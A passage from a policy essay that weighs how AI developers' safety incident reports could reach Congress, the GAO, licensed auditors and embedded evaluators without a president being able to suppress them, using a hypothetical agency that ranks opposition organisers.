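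**A recipient in the legislative branch** could supply the expertise that most committees lack. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, is the obvious candidate. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term, which Congress can end early only by impeachment or by a joint resolution that the president signs or Congress passes over a veto. This design therefore still relies on a protected official, but one outside the branch that *Slaughter* concerned. The president has some influence because he nominates the Comptroller General. The GAO also has trouble getting records from an unwilling White House. In 2002 a judge dismissed its suit for information about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. The House of Representatives bill would use the GAO only to report each year on the market for private auditors, including whether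 they are independent of the industry.

Publication dates work only if outsiders notice when a report is missing. Incident reports have no schedule, but the law could require the developer to announce within a week that it had filed one, without disclosing its contents, so that a committee would know what to subpoena.

Exceptions can make a disclosure deadline ineffective. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack after judging it material, but let the US Attorney General delay disclosure on grounds of national security or public safety. If a report concerned the president, his own appointee would decide whether to delay it. Congress could instead let a judge decide, though that would take longer.

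**Protection for staff** matters at the developer as well as in the government. The FRONTIER Act would not protect employees from being fired for reporting a safety incident. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from an advocacy group for AI regulation, says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, because any member of the public could confidentially report a safety incident to the Under Secretary, though that official is part of the president's administration.

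Federal employees have had a legal right to give information to Congress since 1912. Enforcement is weak because an employee punished for using that right usually has to go through the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president may now be able to dismiss. A right to go straight to a federal court would be more useful, but it would still leave the decision to disclose to one person, who might misunderstand a secret programme and expose something that deserved protection.

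### Auditors and embedded evaluators

The House of Representatives bill would make the largest developers, probably only a handful of companies, hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not revise it first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor could also refer violations directly to any state attorney general who had signed up.

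This would help a great deal with understanding reports, but it would not make auditors fully independent of the developer or the government. The developer chooses its own auditor, as the Gujarati factories did. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to check an auditor's findings, much like the repeat measurements that helped in Gujarat. But the Under Secretary also writes the licensing rules, settles disputes over redactions, and must revoke a licence if new technology has made the auditor's methods obsolete. A government that disliked an auditor could use obsolescence as a pretext for revoking its licence. Licensed auditors would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

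Two developers have begun to admit outside evaluators, though no law requires it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

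Under both arrangements, the company controls the redactions. No government official has a formal role, so the evaluators are, in principle, useful recipients for findings a president would dislike. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a developer under pressure could end a voluntary agreement, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners.

It is also unclear how much evaluators would learn about government customers. They might publish that a model invents grounds for suspicion, but the company would likely treat the name of the agency that asked for those grounds as a confidential contract detail.

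### Should elected leaders control the reports?

A supporter of presidential control could object to nearly everything in the table. Voters didn't choose METR, and a state attorney general who wants to be governor has reasons unrelated to safety for publicising a federal secret. AI now affects war, growth and relations with China, so on this view someone the country can vote out should weigh a dangerous finding against other national interests. If several offices can each release a report, nobody is responsible when one releases a report that should have stayed secret.

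This objection is convincing for a decision such as suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act sensibly gives that decision to the Commerce Secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary but can decide otherwise. The objection is much less convincing as a reason for the president to control who learns of a report, since members of Congress are elected too. Filing reports with both parties' committee leaders answers it better than an independent commission would, because every recipient is accountable to voters.

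The objection still partly holds in real emergencies. If a report describes a flaw that would let anyone shut down a power grid, four extra copies make a leak more likely, and the agencies repairing the flaw may need weeks of secrecy. A short delay that ended automatically would address most of this concern. Reports about official misconduct seldom contain anything as dangerous, although a president would often claim that they did.

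### The opposition organisers again

The FRONTIER Act would still not require the developer to report that the federal agency used its model to rank opposition organisers, even though the developer's own tests showed that the model often invented grounds for investigating them. Nobody has lost control of the model, altered its weights without permission or suffered harm on the scale the bill requires.

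The strongest design would therefore need a different trigger. Congress could require a report whenever a government customer asks for a model that selects people because of their politics, whether or not the government considers the project lawful. The developer would send the same text to the GAO and to the chair and senior minority member of one committee in each chamber, and would announce the filing within a week. The GAO would rerun the tests and publish its findings after 60 days, unless the committee leaders of both parties agreed to wait. The developer's engineers could also take the same facts to the committees on their own, and would have the right to sue if the company punished them.

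The president could not stop this report by dismissing anyone, because the five recipients are all outside the executive branch. Any of the four legislators among them could read the findings aloud in committee. Even if the president's party controlled both chambers, two opposition members would still have copies. GAO staff could check the error rate without the agency's help, provided the developer gave them access to the adapted model.

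He could still target the developer. Its lawyers would remember what happened to Anthropic and would weigh a fine for not filing against the loss of every federal contract. The Justice Department would be unlikely to collect the fine. Congress could let state attorneys general collect it instead, as the FRONTIER Act does for its own duties, but without the clause that lets a federal suit pause a state one. The attorneys general would first have to learn that the developer had not filed, most likely from one of its engineers. If the agency had classified the contract, that engineer would risk prosecution for telling them and could safely approach only the few legislators and staff legally allowed to hear such secrets.

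Even a candid report would cover only what the developer knew, which is the request and how badly the model performed. The agency's files would show whom it had investigated, but the agency could refuse to give them to the GAO or fight a committee's subpoena in court for years. An organiser who read the published findings could sue and ask a judge to order the agency to produce the files.
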